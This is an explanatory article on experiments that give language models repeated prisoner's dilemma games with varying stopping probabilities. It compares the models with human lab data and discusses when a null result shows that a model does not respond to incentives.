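# Do language-model agents respond to changed incentives in games, and when does a null result show that they do not?

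## Repeated games, stopping probabilities and the three possible verdicts

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repeating the game can provide a reason, because defecting now may reduce a player's earnings in later rounds. That reason weakens as further rounds become less likely. Economists have tested this on people since the 1970s. Researchers now run the same games with large language models and check whether changing the incentives changes what the models do.

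Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described a repeated prisoner's dilemma to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and told it that the interaction ends after each round with probability 0.01. They asked for its choice in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, 50 times per situation. It cooperated every time in four of the five situations and never in the fifth, where it had just cooperated and its partner had defected. The counts were identical when the researchers raised the stopping probability to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, even though a probability of 0.5 shortens the average game from 100 rounds to two.

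Pal and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 "seems to ignore changes in the game's stopping probability", but the same model cooperated 0 times out of 50 when their prompt described a single encounter and included a sentence ruling out any further interaction. So something about the future, or about the words that describe it, does affect the model. The identical counts therefore don't establish that it takes no account of how long the game will last.

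### The game and its length

The usual notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also follows, has four payoffs. T is the temptation, earned by defecting on a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Pal and colleagues mostly use the values that the political scientist Robert Axelrod chose for his well-known computer tournaments:

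| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, so game theorists call it dominant. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Experimenters often add the condition that 2R exceeds T + S, so that a pair cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). The condition holds here because 6 exceeds 5.

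In a repeated game, defecting can also affect a player's points in later rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Defecting brings the player 5 points now instead of 3, a gain of 2. From the next round on, the player can get at most 1 point a round instead of 3, a loss of at least 2 each round. Whether defecting raises the player's expected total therefore depends on how many more rounds there are likely to be.

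Economists usually describe this with the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another round follows. Pal and colleagues use the stopping probability w, the chance that the game ends after a round, so w = 1 − δ. The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected length is therefore

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 1/w,

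which gives 100 rounds at w = 0.01, 10 at w = 0.1, 5 at w = 0.2 and 2 at w = 0.5. These averages hide a wide spread. At w = 0.5 half of all games end after a single round, and at w = 0.01 about half are over by round 69. The chance of stopping also has no memory. A game with w = 0.01 that has already gone on for thirty rounds still has 99 more ahead of it on average, just as it had after the first.

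Against the unforgiving partner above, a player who defects therefore gains 2 points immediately but loses, on average, 99 × 2 = 198 points of later earnings when w = 0.01, and 1 × 2 = 2 points when w = 0.5. Pal and colleagues thus changed the incentive from a large advantage for cooperating to an exact tie. They did not test a value of w above 0.5, where defecting on such a partner would earn more than cooperating (the next section derives this threshold). In the opening case, then, a model could go on cooperating in the first round at w = 0.5 without making a mistake against that partner.

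For the laboratory experiment in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had a participant roll a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game continued. The continuation probability δ was 1/2 or 3/4, and the games lasted 1.91 and 3.73 rounds on average, close to the expected 2 and 4. The "shadow" in the title is the influence of possible later rounds on a current choice. John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that discounting later payoffs by a constant factor each round is mathematically equivalent to a fixed chance of stopping. Some experiments with language models state a discount factor instead of a stopping probability.

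If instead both players know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so a self-interested player defects. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so the same argument applies to round nine and to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. A prompt with a fixed length of ten rounds and a prompt with a stopping probability of w = 0.1 therefore describe games with the same expected length but quite different incentives.

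### What the player is

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To make the model a player, researchers describe the game in the prompt, the text they give the model. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used prompts containing the rules and payoffs, the history of play, and a question asking for a choice. They prompted two models, took a one-token answer from each, and added both choices and scores to the history before the next round. Each game lasted ten rounds. The options were labelled F and J. Pal and colleagues use L and R, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the colours blue and yellow. Neutral labels make it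 less likely that the model just reproduces what its training texts contain about a famous game.

In this kind of set-up, the model learns about the particular game only from the prompt, so an incentive that the researchers leave out cannot have an effect. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work, which described games of random length with a known upper limit. The games all ran for fifteen rounds, and the prompts gave the current round number but no information about the end. Cooperation stayed at about 0.89 to 0.95 through round fifteen. This would have been a striking failure of backward induction if the models had known the length. Because they had not been told it, the result does not show how they handle a known ending.

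The researcher also chooses a temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are picked. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always or nearly always takes the most probable token. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for four of their five models. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41 of 50 identical first rounds.

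Sampling at temperature 0 can hide a response to changed incentives. Suppose a higher stopping probability lowers the model's probability for the cooperative letter from 0.99 to 0.60. At temperature 1, the cooperation rate falls by 39 percentage points. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable letter, which is still the cooperative one, so the count of cooperative choices stays at 50 out of 50.

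### Calls, rounds, games and runs

Papers in this field report large numbers of observations, which may be calls, rounds, games or runs. A call is one request to a model and the model's answer. A round is one play of the payoff table, with a choice from each player. A game is the whole series of rounds between the same players, until the stopping rule or the fixed length ends it. Economists often call this a "supergame" or "match". A run is one execution of the experimental set-up from a fresh start, and it may contain a single game or a tournament with hundreds.

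Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, test 40 ten-round games in each setting and count 400 decisions. These decisions are not all independent, because one early defection can set off defections for the rest of a game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which varies the discount factor in a related game about giving, averages each setting over five runs with different random seeds. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, fill 24 seats with language models and give each type of model four of them, so some of the players are copies of one another. The later section on sample size calculates how much such dependence weakens the evidence.

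In most of their roughly 40,000 calls, Pal and colleagues wrote the outcome of an imaginary previous round into the prompt and asked for the next choice, without having the model play a game. Fifty such calls give fifty answers to one hypothetical question. The advantage is that the answers together specify a strategy, a rule for what the player does in every situation, including ones that might never come up in actual play. Four strategies recur in this literature, and all of them cooperate in the first round.

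| Strategy | Rule | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected | It defected, the other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the other player's last choice | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat the last choice after earning 5 or 3, switch after earning 1 or 0 | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
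| Forgiver | Defect only after being exploited | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The choices of Claude Sonnet 4 in the opening case are those of Forgiver, at every value of w.

The strategies in the table differ only in the last two columns, after the player has itself defected. Two players using any of these strategies will cooperate throughout, so an observer who records only the cooperation rate cannot tell which strategy they are using or notice a switch from one to another. In the data of Pal and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 changes its play in a way that games between two copies of it would have shown almost nothing of. At every w, it almost always cooperates in the first round and after mutual cooperation, but after exploiting its partner it went back to cooperating 43 times in 50 at w = 0.01 and only 9 times in 50 at w = 0.5.

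### Response, absence, or neither

That drop from 43 to 9 is a response because behaviour changed with the incentive by more than chance can plausibly explain. A change in the opposite direction from the one theory predicts is also a response. For example, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's models became more forgiving, not less, when the chance of termination rose from 10% to 25%.

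For the smaller step from w = 0.01 to w = 0.2, GPT-5's count falls from 43 to 39. A standard 95% interval for the difference, treating the calls as independent, runs from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The result is undetermined because the data are consistent with both no effect and a fall large enough to matter. A paper that reported "no significant effect of stopping probability" would be correct, but many readers would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 does not respond to the change.

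To show that an effect is absent, someone has to say, before seeing the data, how large an effect would still be too small to matter, and the data then have to rule out anything larger (a later section covers the equivalence tests that do this). The opening case appears at first to meet this standard. For 50 cooperative choices out of 50, Pal and colleagues give an interval of 0.93 to 1.00, so a difference between two such rates is unlikely to exceed about 7 percentage points. A reader who had set the threshold at 10 points beforehand could conclude that the effect was absent.

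The interval treats the calls as fifty independent draws, but at temperature 0, with one fixed wording, they come closer to one answer repeated fifty times. They are therefore much stronger evidence about that prompt than about the model. They cannot rule out a shift in the underlying probabilities too small to change the most probable token, or a change of behaviour at values of w above 0.5. The model cooperated in 0 out of 50 calls in the single encounter, so its first-round cooperation is not fixed. But that prompt differs in several lines, so either the loss of future rounds or the new wording could explain the difference. Whether Claude Sonnet 4 responds to the stopping probability is therefore undetermined.

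Economists' first experiments on continuation probabilities with human players found small and partly contradictory effects, and in 1995 Alvin Roth wrote that "the results remain equivocal". Dal Bó and Fréchette show that the effect becomes large once people have played several repeated games and understand what they are doing. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the early results that continuation probabilities don't affect experienced players.

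The distinction matters to anyone who relies on incentives to predict or steer what agents do. Suppose a company runs a marketplace where software agents trade repeatedly, and is considering longer contracts to discourage cheating. If the agents have been shown not to respond to the length of a relationship, the company can drop the idea and work on their instructions instead. If the result is merely undetermined, the company may be dropping something that works. It would probably be worse to read "no effect" as a promise that the agents will stay cooperative and shorten the contracts, because the agents might then cheat more, a possibility that fifty calls to one prompt could not have ruled out.

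## What a change of incentive should do: theory and human players

An unchanged count is evidence that a player ignores incentives only if the change in incentives should have altered its choices. Game theory gives two values of δ at which the better choice can switch, and a way to calculate how strong the case for cooperating is at any other value. Laboratory experiments show that people partly follow this theory, to a degree that depends on their experience and on what they know about their partner.

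### The equilibrium threshold

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round that takes place, so the expected total is R times the expected number of rounds:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once earns T in the first round. The partner then defects for ever, and the best reply is to defect as well, for P a round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

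Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R. The equilibrium threshold is therefore

δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 (in the order T, R, P, S), this is 2/4 = 0.5. Because δ is the same after every round, the comparison is the same in every round. A player with good reason to cooperate in round one has the same reason in round thirty, so cooperating for a while and then defecting is never the best strategy against this partner.

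Grim trigger is the harshest punishment, so if it cannot make cooperation worthwhile, no other threat can. Above δ*, two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at every δ. The theory therefore allows cooperation above δ* but does not require it. A player convinced that its partner will always defect should defect at δ = 0.99 just as it would at δ = 0.1, so a null result can come from a rational player.

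### Doubt about the partner

Most players are unsure what their partner will do. Researchers usually model this, as Dal Bó and Fréchette do in their survey, by supposing that each player either plays grim trigger or always defects.

If the partner plays grim trigger, starting with cooperation costs T − R in the first round and then brings R instead of P in each later round. After the first round, δ/(1 − δ) further rounds are expected, so the net gain is

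G = (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R).

If the partner always defects, the player who starts by cooperating gets S instead of P in the first round and defects from then on. The loss is L = P − S, however long the game lasts.

Let q be the probability that the partner is the conditional cooperator. Cooperating is worthwhile if qG ≥ (1 − q)L, so the least belief that justifies it is

q = L/(G + L),

provided that G is not negative. If G is negative, δ is below δ* and no belief is enough.

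The risk-dominance threshold is the δ at which this least belief equals one half. There G = L, so (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) = (T − R) + (P − S). Solving for δ gives

(T + P − R − S)/(T − S),

which is 3/5 = 0.6 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. S appears in this formula and not in δ*, because the cost of being exploited matters only to someone who thinks exploitation possible.

For the same payoffs, G = 2δ/(1 − δ) − 2 and L = 1:

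| δ | Gain if the partner plays grim trigger | Loss if the partner always defects | Least belief that justifies cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 196 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the least belief that justifies cooperating rises by 0.08 in the first step and by 0.5 in the last. Between 0.99 and 0.8, a player should change its choice only if it puts the chance of a cooperative partner between half a percent and 14%. If players' beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 14% of players would switch to defection over that range, and nearly all the others would switch between 0.8 and 0.5. So a null result between 0.99 and 0.8 is close to what the theory predicts. Three of the four stopping probabilities that Pal and colleagues gave their models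 (0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) correspond to values of δ in this range, and the fourth is exactly at δ*.

The calculation keeps the player's belief about the partner fixed, although a player might reasonably expect a partner to be less cooperative when the game is likely to be short. It also compares only two complete strategies, so it does not show how readily a player should forgive a defection, and that can change while the opening move stays the same.

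The thresholds also depend on the payoffs, so δ alone is a poor measure of the incentive to cooperate. With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, δ* is 35/65, or about 0.54, and the risk-dominance threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.5, cooperating loses 5 points even against grim trigger, so no belief about the other player justifies it. At δ = 0.75, it gains 55 points against grim trigger and loses 25 against a constant defector, so it is worthwhile if the player puts the chance of facing grim trigger above about 0.31. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 is a much sharper test than moving from 0.99 to 0.8, a step of similar size, because it crosses both thresholds and the other move crosses neither.

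### Multiplying the payoffs

Both thresholds are ratios of differences between payoffs. If every payoff is ten times as large, so is every difference, and the tens cancel:

(10T − 10R)/(10T − 10P) = (T − R)/(T − P).

The same happens in the risk-dominance threshold and in the least belief, where G and L both grow tenfold. Adding a constant to all four payoffs also has no effect, because the differences between them stay the same. A player who maximises expected points should therefore play a game with payoffs of 500, 300, 100 and 0 exactly as it plays one with 5, 3, 1 and 0. But raising only P, from 1 to 2, moves δ* from 0.5 to 0.67 and the risk-dominance threshold from 0.6 to 0.8.

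Economists reduce the four payoffs to two numbers. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). Dividing by R − P expresses both relative to the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Then δ* = g/(1 + g), and the risk-dominance threshold is (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). When T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5.

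Real people might still care about the scale, perhaps because they think harder when more money is at stake. To check this, Dal Bó and Fréchette included each experiment's multiplying factor and added constant in their statistical model of first-round cooperation. Neither was statistically significant in the first, seventh or fifteenth game people played. They also cite an experiment by Kagel and Schley in which stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars did not affect cooperation. These null results don't prove that scale has no effect, so the human evidence for invariance is weaker than the algebra.

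### A known last round

None of this applies when both players know which round is last. In a game of exactly four rounds with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner known to play grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 12 points and defecting from the start earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The best plan is to cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth, which earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14.

A partner who can work this out loses nothing by defecting in round three, and by backward induction the same reasoning leads to defection in every earlier round. This reasoning requires a known final round, so it does not apply to a game with a constant chance of stopping after each round.

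The argument is strongest for the last round, where defecting pays more points whatever the partner does. Defecting in the first of four rounds also requires each player to be confident that the other reasons the same way, and that the other shares this confidence. As Dal Bó notes, if some players stick to grim trigger regardless, cooperating early can be sensible even in a game of known length. Cooperating in the first round may therefore just mean that a player expects a less calculating partner, whereas cooperating in the final round is a clear mistake if the player wants only points.

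Players who reason backward from a known last round have no more reason to cooperate in a long fixed-length game than in a short one. Fixed-length games are therefore a good control. If a higher continuation probability δ raises cooperation only because people cooperate more in longer games, then a fixed-length game as long as the expected length under that δ should raise it just as much.

### What people do

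Dal Bó designed his 2005 experiment to make this comparison. Half of the sessions had random endings, with δ at 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the other half had games of exactly one, two or four rounds. The 390 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and earned money in proportion to their points. No two people met more than once, and the pairing ensured that a player's choices could not influence anyone they would meet later. Each condition lasted up to ten games, and the main results leave out the first three, in which people were still learning.

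Some sessions used the payoffs 100, 65, 35 and 10, and others used 100, 75, 45 and 10. The second set has a lower equilibrium threshold (0.45) but the same risk-dominance threshold (0.67). The table shows cooperation over all rounds. The last two columns are calculated from the shares of mutual and one-sided cooperation that Dal Bó reports.

| Expected rounds | Known length | Random ending, all sessions | Random ending, 100/65/35/10 | Random ending, 100/75/45/10 |
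|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (δ = 0) | 10.3% | 9.2% | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (δ = 0.5) | 10.1% | 27.4% | 17% | 32% |
| 4 (δ = 0.75) | 21.4% | 37.6% | 36% | 39% |

Dal Bó prints the pooled rates for δ = 0.5 and 0.75 only as rounded percentages. The decimals come from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, which uses the pooled rates as its human benchmark. But the models in that paper were given only the payoffs 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the fairer comparison is the fourth column, where people hardly responded when δ rose from 0 to 0.5.

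Cooperation was 28 percentage points higher in games with a random ending and an expected four rounds than in one-round games, and 11 points higher in games with a known four rounds. Length alone therefore accounts for some of the effect, but well under half. First rounds allow a cleaner comparison because the expected future is then equally long in both kinds of game. In the first round, 46.2% of people cooperated in the random-ending games (δ = 0.75) and 34.6% in the four-round games. Cooperation in the four-round games fell to 10.6% by the last round, about the rate in one-round games. People evidently understood that the last round is different, but about a third still cooperated in the first round of the four-round games, where full backward induction rules it out.

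The results for the two payoff sets fit the equilibrium threshold, δ*, well. With the first set, cooperation rose by about 4 points when δ went from 0 to 0.5, which crosses neither threshold. It rose by about 18 more when δ went to 0.75, which crosses both. With the second set, cooperation rose by about 24 points when δ went from 0 to 0.5, which crosses δ*. It rose by only 7 at the next step, which crosses the risk-dominance threshold, so this experiment gives that threshold less support.

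The order of the conditions also affected behaviour. At δ = 0.5, cooperation was 15.3% in sessions that began with single encounters and 38.0% in sessions that began with δ = 0.75, even though the payoffs and the continuation probability were the same. This difference was nearly as large as the one produced by the largest change of incentive in the split results.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data of 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. They look mainly at first-round choices, because later choices depend on what the partner has done. In the first game people played, 34% cooperated when δ was below δ*, where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 51% cooperated when δ was at or above δ*. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%. The gap widened mostly because people learned to defect when δ was below δ*. In *The Evolution of Cooperation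 in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same decline in an experiment where each participant played between 23 and 77 repeated games.

Crossing a threshold still does not guarantee cooperation. Where cooperation was risk dominant, 56% cooperated in the seventh game, against 16% where it was not, but individual experiments differed widely. Two experiments with δ = 0.875 were above the risk-dominance threshold. In one, cooperating was worthwhile if a player believed the chance of a cooperative partner was at least about 0.05, and 86% cooperated. In the other, the loss from being exploited was much larger, the minimum belief needed was 0.35, and only about a third cooperated. This minimum therefore predicts cooperation better than which side of a threshold a game is on.

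### When the partner is a known robot

If doubt about the partner holds people back, removing the doubt should make them respond more strongly to δ. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) tested this with 100 students who played against a computer program. The instructions explained that the program played grim trigger, a quiz checked that participants had understood, and the screen showed the program's next move before each choice. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, δ* is 0.5, and the risk-dominance threshold no longer matters because the partner's strategy is certain. Each student played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. Cooperating was the right choice at 0.67 and 0.7, and defecting at 0.1, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.4.

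First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76.25% at δ = 0.7. Using the survey's estimates, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation between people playing each other would rise over the same range from 45.5% to 56% without experience, and from 16.1% to 62.7% after 25 games. Certainty about the partner seems to strengthen the response considerably. But part of the difference may arise because every student met all six probabilities in quick succession, which could have drawn attention to them.

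But cooperation rose more below the theoretical threshold than across it. In the regression estimates, it was 47 points higher at δ = 0.4 than at 0.1, although defecting is the better choice at both. From 0.4 to 0.7, across the threshold, it rose by only about another 22 points. Two of the 100 students made the best choice throughout, and 52 cooperated at least once after defecting, when the program was certain to punish them for the rest of the game. People treat δ as a matter of degree, even when the best choice switches at a single point. So a model that played identically at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.4 would follow the theory more closely than these students did.

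### A human yardstick

The survey's regression coefficients also give a rough idea of how people would respond in the game that Pal and colleagues described to their models. Putting g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5 into them yields these first-round cooperation rates:

| Game in the session | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 58% | 57% | 51% |
| Seventh | 67% | 63% | 58% | 43% |
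| Fifteenth | 81% | 75% | 68% | 43% |

The last row is imprecise because the standard error of its coefficient on δ is a third of the coefficient. The column for 0.99 is an extrapolation, since none of the pooled experiments went above 0.95. With those caveats, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.8 would reduce human cooperation by about 3 points among beginners and 13 among experienced players. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce cooperation by about another 5 points among beginners and 25 among experienced players.

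It isn't obvious which row a language model belongs with. A model that answers a fresh prompt has no earlier games in the experiment to learn from, which suggests the first row. But its training texts probably include more about the repeated prisoner's dilemma than most students have read before they enter a laboratory. The choice of row affects what a null result can mean, because the expected human response over the whole range from 0.99 to 0.5 is about 8 points in the first row and 39 in the last. An experiment large enough to detect a 39-point response could easily miss an 8-point one.

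## Experiments that change the probability of another round

Four groups of researchers have told language models how likely a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to continue, changed that likelihood and recorded what the models then did. A player who wants only points should change its choice mainly where δ crosses one of the two thresholds, so a null result means more in some of these experiments than in others. Three of them compare as follows:

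| Study | T, R, P, S | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Values of δ | Steps that cross a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | Only 0.8 to 0.5, which crosses the risk-dominance threshold and stops exactly at δ* |
| *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* | 100, 65, 35, 10 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | Only 0.5 to 0.75, which crosses both |
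| *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9, 0.75, 0.25 | Only 0.75 to 0.25, which crosses both |

The fourth test, by Akata and colleagues, covers only GPT-4, and its result differs so much from the others that it is discussed separately below.

### First moves

First moves are the cleanest measure of a response to δ. These are the numbers of cooperative first moves, out of 50, that Pal and colleagues obtained from each model:

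| Model | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | Single encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model whose first move depends visibly on w. Its cooperation rate falls by 78 percentage points, about twice what the human data predict for experienced players over the same range, and at w = 0.5 it plays almost as it does in a single encounter. About half of the fall comes before w reaches 0.2, where, in theory, only players who already think a cooperative partner very unlikely have a reason to stop cooperating. Gemini therefore responds gradually to the probability, as the students in the previous section did.

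The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a second table in the same supplement gives different figures. It lists the cooperation probabilities that Pal and colleagues use to infer each model's strategy. For Gemini's first move, these are 0.98, 0.74, 0.50 and 0.46, which would be 49, 37, 25 and 23 answers out of 50. The two tables therefore cannot describe the same calls. In the second table the fall is 52 percentage points, which is still a large response.

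GPT-4o and GPT-5 open almost the same way as Claude Sonnet 4, so if any of the three models switches, it may do so above w = 0.5, where the researchers did not test.

The prompt may also have made these models less responsive to w. The main text describes the sentence about the stopping probability as a replacement for "Your interaction is over several rounds", but the prompt printed in the supplement contains both sentences. At w = 0.5, "several rounds" suggests a longer interaction than the stopping probability implies. A model that gave more weight to "several rounds" would have a reason to cooperate whatever the value of w.

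Llama 3.3 cooperates 50 times out of 50 even when the prompt rules out any further interaction. Its first move therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether more interaction will follow, and the constant cooperation rate in its row means something different from the one in Claude's.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* tests probabilities of another round below the equilibrium threshold, where the other three models might have switched. It ran tournaments of 24 agents. The standard version had two copies each of ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent once, for a total of 276 games. Between phases, strategies that had earned more points per move than average gained copies and weaker ones lost them. Before each move,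 the models received a prompt with the payoffs, the chance of termination and up to 20 earlier moves. They were told to maximise their total score and to give a reason followed by a letter.

The researchers ran tournaments with a termination probability of 10%, 25% and 75%. These are the shares of all decisions in which each model cooperated:

| Model | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | not run |
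| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret because each tournament ran only once and evolution changed the mix of opponents. The last column is an exception. With a 75% chance of stopping, the average game lasts 1.33 rounds, so about three quarters of all decisions are first moves. Even if all of Gemini's cooperative choices there were first moves, it opened with cooperation in only about 3% of its games. With a 10% chance of stopping, it must have opened with cooperation far more often, because it rarely returned to cooperation after any defection and could hardly have reached an 85% cooperation rate otherwise. The mix of opponents cannot explain this change, because the prompt contains only the history of the current game and a model making a first move therefore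 has no information about its opponent.

By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini cooperated in at least 94% of first moves. No belief about the partner justifies cooperating at δ = 0.25, which is below δ*, so this is a plain error for a player told to maximise its score. It is also the clearest null in these experiments, because the change in incentive crossed both thresholds and the model still cooperated. The tournament eliminated GPT-4o mini by the third phase, even though it averaged 2.171 points per move against Gemini's 2.207. The rule for allocating copies squares each strategy's relative score, which exaggerates small gaps.

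The models' written reasons may help explain the difference between them. Two other language models classified a random tenth of the reasons by whether they referred to the length of the game. In the 75% tournament, where both classifiers agreed, 146 of Gemini's 148 reasons did, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of GPT-4o mini's reasons quotes the 75% chance correctly and then recommends cooperation because "this could foster trust", so in that case the probability appeared in the model's reasoning without changing its choice.

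It is harder to establish whether such reasons cause the choices. In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the decisions where its reason mentioned the horizon and in 81.6% of those where it did not. In the 10% tournament, the two rates were almost equal, at 87.2% and 85.3%. We would expect this pattern if thinking about the end makes Gemini defect only when the end is near. But the opponent's earlier defections could also have led Gemini both to defect and to mention a short game.

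### After somebody has defected

Three of the models in the first table open the same way at every w, but they might still become less forgiving as another round becomes less likely. Pal and colleagues expected this, since there is less to gain from repairing a relationship that will probably end soon. We can check this directly using their hypothetical previous rounds. The table below gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 in the two situations where the models differ most.

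| Model | Previous round | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | It exploited its partner | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both defected | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | It exploited its partner | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both defected | 24 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | It exploited its partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Both defected | 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 |
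| GPT-5 | It exploited its partner | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | Both defected | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | It exploited its partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Both defected | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Behavior barely changes with w in the other two situations. After mutual cooperation, every model always cooperates, except Gemini at w = 0.5, where its count drops to 44. After being exploited, all five models always defect. Theory predicts less tolerance of exploitation at higher w, but the cooperation count is already zero at the lowest w and cannot fall, so these rows don't test the prediction.

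GPT-5 follows the theory most closely. Its counts hardly change between w = 0.01 and w = 0.2, a range that contains no threshold, and drop sharply in both situations at the one step that crosses the risk-dominance threshold. GPT-5 was also the only model the researchers ran with "high" reasoning effort, and they did not fix its temperature. Either could contribute to the difference from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's answers after mutual defection go up and then down, which Pal and colleagues call non-monotonic. This pattern is not safe to rely on, because the supplement's second table gives 0.82, 0.26, 0.54 and 0.56 for the same cells (41, 13, 27 and 28 answers). At w = 0.01 the two tables differ by 24 answers, more than any two values of w differ in the first table. The two tables agree for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama.

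A model can respond to a changed incentive without playing well. Only Gemini and GPT-5 adapt in the expected direction, but Pal and colleagues calculate that their inferred strategies are not equilibrium strategies at any of the four values of w. Llama's choices match grim trigger at every w. That strategy remains an equilibrium over the whole range tested, so Llama had no reason to change.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, isn't one either, and it is easy to work out why. Suppose the partner defects in every round. Forgiver cooperates in round one, is exploited, and defects in round two. Both have now defected, so Forgiver cooperates again in round three, and the cycle repeats. The constant defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, and its expected total is

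5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + … = (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²).

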